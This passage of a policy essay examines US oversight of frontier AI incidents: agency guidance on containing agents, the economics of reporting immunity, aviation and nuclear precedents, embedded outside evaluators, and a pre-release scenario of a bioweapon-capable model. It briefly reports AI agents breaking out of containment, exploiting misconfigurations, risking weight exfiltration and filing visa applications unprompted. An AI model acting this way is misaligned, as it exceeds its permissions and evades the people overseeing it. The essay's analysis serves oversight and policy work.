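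The three agencies published their voluntary practices the next day. They advise developers to limit agents' network access, preferably to a list of approved addresses, and to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. They also advise blocking channels through which an agent could copy model weights, and verifying that containment works before restarting an agent after an incident. If Anthropic had followed this advice in January, it would probably have prevented most of the break-ins. But the advice came nine months later, and nobody has to follow it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing among the areas for future activity.

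By November the emphasis had moved from warnings to reassurance. According to a Reuters account relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), task force members met on November 12 and discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed standards for AI developers' own incident reports, but adopted no rule or legal protection.

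On December 7, a White House memo told regulatory agencies to "immediately review" their policies and find lawful ways to encourage voluntary sharing of information about cyber threats, according to Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, adds that agencies have a year to encourage such sharing and are expected to propose ways to reduce the liability that a report can bring. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they report.

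The memo does not grant immunity. An agency can decide not to fine a company that comes forward, but it generally can't stop victims or state attorneys general from suing. Congress can, and it did so in part with a 2015 law that protects companies from liability for sharing certain cyber threat information. A temporary extension keeps those protections in place until December 11, and industry groups want them to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Even if Congress renews the law, it fits AI incidents imperfectly, because a company might share details of a software flaw under it, but a model filing visa applications without being told to is not an ordinary cyber threat.

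### What immunity costs

As Hoefer points out, a report candid enough to help other developers can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor.

A company will report an incident if reporting costs less than it expects to lose by hiding it. Suppose only the company knows about an incident, and reporting it would cost $20 million in fines and lawsuits. If the company hides it, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, in which case the company pays the $20 million plus a $1 million penalty for concealment. Hiding the incident costs $2.1 million on average, so the company hides it.

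If the government and the courts forgave most of the liability for reported incidents, so that reporting cost only $2 million, the company would report. The incident would cost it about $2 million with or without immunity, so immunity would hardly reduce its reason to take care, and officials would get a report they would otherwise have missed.

The calculation changes for a harm too large to hide. If outsiders had a 95% chance of discovering the incident anyway, hiding it would cost the company almost $20 million on average. Immunity would then save the company about $18 million, and officials would learn little they wouldn't have found out without it. Immunity therefore makes most sense for near misses and small accidents that nobody else would notice, and least sense for deaths or large public disasters. The government could instead raise the penalty for concealment, which California limits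 to $1 million, but at a 10% chance of discovery the penalty would have to exceed $180 million to persuade the company to report without immunity.

Aviation similarly separates incident reporting from enforcement. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't get the warning. The Federal Aviation Administration started a confidential reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the reports in 1976.

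A pilot who makes an unintentional mistake can report it to NASA within ten days. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation but normally waives the penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years. The program has collected more than two million reports.

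Some of this would transfer to AI. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so it could receive reports much as NASA does. The Super Intelligence Force is a worse choice because FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson is one of its four leaders, and a laboratory that confides in the task force may be telling the head of the agency investigating it. Michael's system would be housed in the Pentagon, which buys AI from some of the same companies.

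Anonymity would protect frontier AI developers less well than it protects pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which developer had submitted a report. Protection would have to come from limits on how officials and courts may use the report. American law already bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports on air crashes as evidence in suits for damages. Lawyers can still use the underlying facts, so victims keep their right to compensation.

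Broad immunity would also conflict with another of the administration's policies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that in October the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Experts told Bloomberg that American law might not cover AI agents that act on their own. Without new rules, shielding companies from lawsuits would leave very little to deter them from causing harm.

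### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators working inside a company make incidents harder to hide. If they raised the chance of discovery in the example from 10% to 50%, a concealment penalty of just over $20 million would be enough to make the company report even without immunity.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its own staff's. The announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

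OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks may be reasonable while engineers fix a flaw, but it could also make a warning come too late to affect a release.

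Evaluators with this kind of access may also find problems that the FTC would miss if it only demanded documents, because its investigators have to know what to ask for.

Bank examiners enter a bank under federal law, and the bank can't send them away. METR, however, is inside Anthropic by agreement. If Anthropic ended the agreement, METR would lose its access, and no American official has a clear power to restore it. Anthropic would face some embarrassment, and it would be deceptive to keep advertising independent oversight. S.B. 53 adds a little pressure because a large developer's framework must explain how it uses outside evaluators. Dropping them could require the developer to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A law could do better by requiring a company to replace any evaluator it dismisses and letting the departing evaluator report directly to the government.

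### The White House accord and self-regulation

The leaders of several AI companies signed a safety accord with President Trump in September 2026. Stan notes that Trump has called it "morally binding", which is accurate because the pledge carries no legal penalties. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord.

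Experience with an earlier pledge is mixed. Companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of the companies on whether public evidence showed that they had kept those commitments. The average score was just over 50%, and only 17% for securing model weights. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, where secrecy can be useful, but the public has little reason to rely on promises that outsiders can't check.

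The FTC could give the accord some force by charging companies that falsely told customers they followed it with deception. A company could avoid this risk by not joining the accord or by describing its commitments vaguely.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers regulate themselves through a mutual insurer, a company owned by the firms it insures. The developers would fund the insurer, which would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Each developer would have a reason to care about its rivals' carelessness because it would help pay for their accidents. Members also know enough to question one another's engineers. As with any insurer, though, they would have no financial reason to prevent losses larger than the fund could pay.

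The American nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect members' plants. A mutual insurer considers the inspection results when it sets premiums. The institute has a good reputation, but it needed the government's help with at least one stubborn member. For years it criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the utility's leaders to resign.

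An AI self-regulator would have no comparable American agency behind it, so a developer that disliked its verdict could leave. The self-regulator would also be a group of competitors with influence over one another's products, so the FTC and the courts would have to make sure members didn't use safety as an excuse to hold back a rival.

### Washington against the states

The strongest legal duties for American developers come from the states, and the Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress, which could, has so far not done so.

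The same order told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs, and the FTC's proposed 2026 policy statement addresses that question. Suppose a state makes a company adjust a hiring tool's scores so that they don't disadvantage a particular group. On the federal theory, the company would violate Section 5 by obeying the state, because it would mislead employers who bought the tool expecting its most accurate scores.

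This theory has serious weaknesses. A company could usually avoid deceiving buyers by telling them about the adjustment, and so obey both laws. Section 5 doesn't expressly override state law, and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside it for decades. A policy statement also doesn't bind judges, though it could still influence companies, because the FTC would be announcing that it might investigate them for complying with a state's rules.

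The theory is a weak argument against S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act, because they mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents rather than change what a model tells its users. The administration's better argument is that developers shouldn't have to follow 50 different reporting systems. That burden is real, though the two main state laws are currently similar and apply only to very large companies.

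California's emergency services office can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates California law. The state could therefore make a voluntary federal standard legally binding for developers that choose it, if federal agencies wrote one with firm enough deadlines.

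### A dangerous model three weeks before release

Suppose that in February 2027 a developer's own testers find that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The filters meant to block such help are weak. Executives still plan to offer the model to the public in three weeks because a competitor is about to release something similar.

The developer may not have to report the discovery to any American official before release. The testers asked the model for help and it complied, so it took no uninstructed action and the event was not a federal control incident. Nobody has been hurt, so it was not a critical safety incident under California law either. Large developers must send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but normally only every three months. The public report is not due until the developer releases the model.

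An employee could tell the California attorney general about the release, and S.B. 53 protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation. If the release would break the developer's own framework, the attorney general might ask a judge to block it under the state's general law against unlawful business practices, though nobody has tested that argument. If the framework allowed the release, the attorney general would have much weaker grounds for blocking it. New York would be in a similar position because it dropped its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases.

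Embedded evaluators would probably know of the danger within days. They could urge the executives to wait, and they could try to publish a warning, but a redaction or a requested delay could keep the important part from the public until after the release. Government testers have examined some models before release under voluntary agreements since 2024. They might also find the danger, but they would have to persuade the company.

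The European Commission would already know that the model existed. A developer that had signed the EU's voluntary code would also have to send the Commission a report on the model's risks by about the time of release. The Commission could restrict the model in Europe, and a developer might improve the filters everywhere rather than lose that market. Or the developer could release the model only in the United States, where the Commission has no authority.

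| Who might act | What they would probably know beforehand | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Nothing, without a tip | Ask a judge for an injunction, if it could show that injury was likely |
| California | Nothing specific, without a tip | Seek an injunction on an untested theory, or a penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Nothing specific, without a tip | Seek a penalty for breaking a reporting or publication duty |
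| Super Intelligence Force | Only what the company volunteered | Apply political pressure |
| Embedded evaluators | Nearly everything within their agreed scope | Warn the company, and the public if the contract allows |
| European Commission | That the model exists, and perhaps its main risks | Restrict or recall the model in the EU |
| A licensing authority, if Congress created one | The test results | Refuse permission |

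OpenAI is a partial exception. When it restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt a release. They could do this because charity law gave them a say in the restructuring, and most of OpenAI's competitors need no such approval. At those companies, the directors and executives who want to release the model are the only people in the United States who could certainly stop it in those three weeks.
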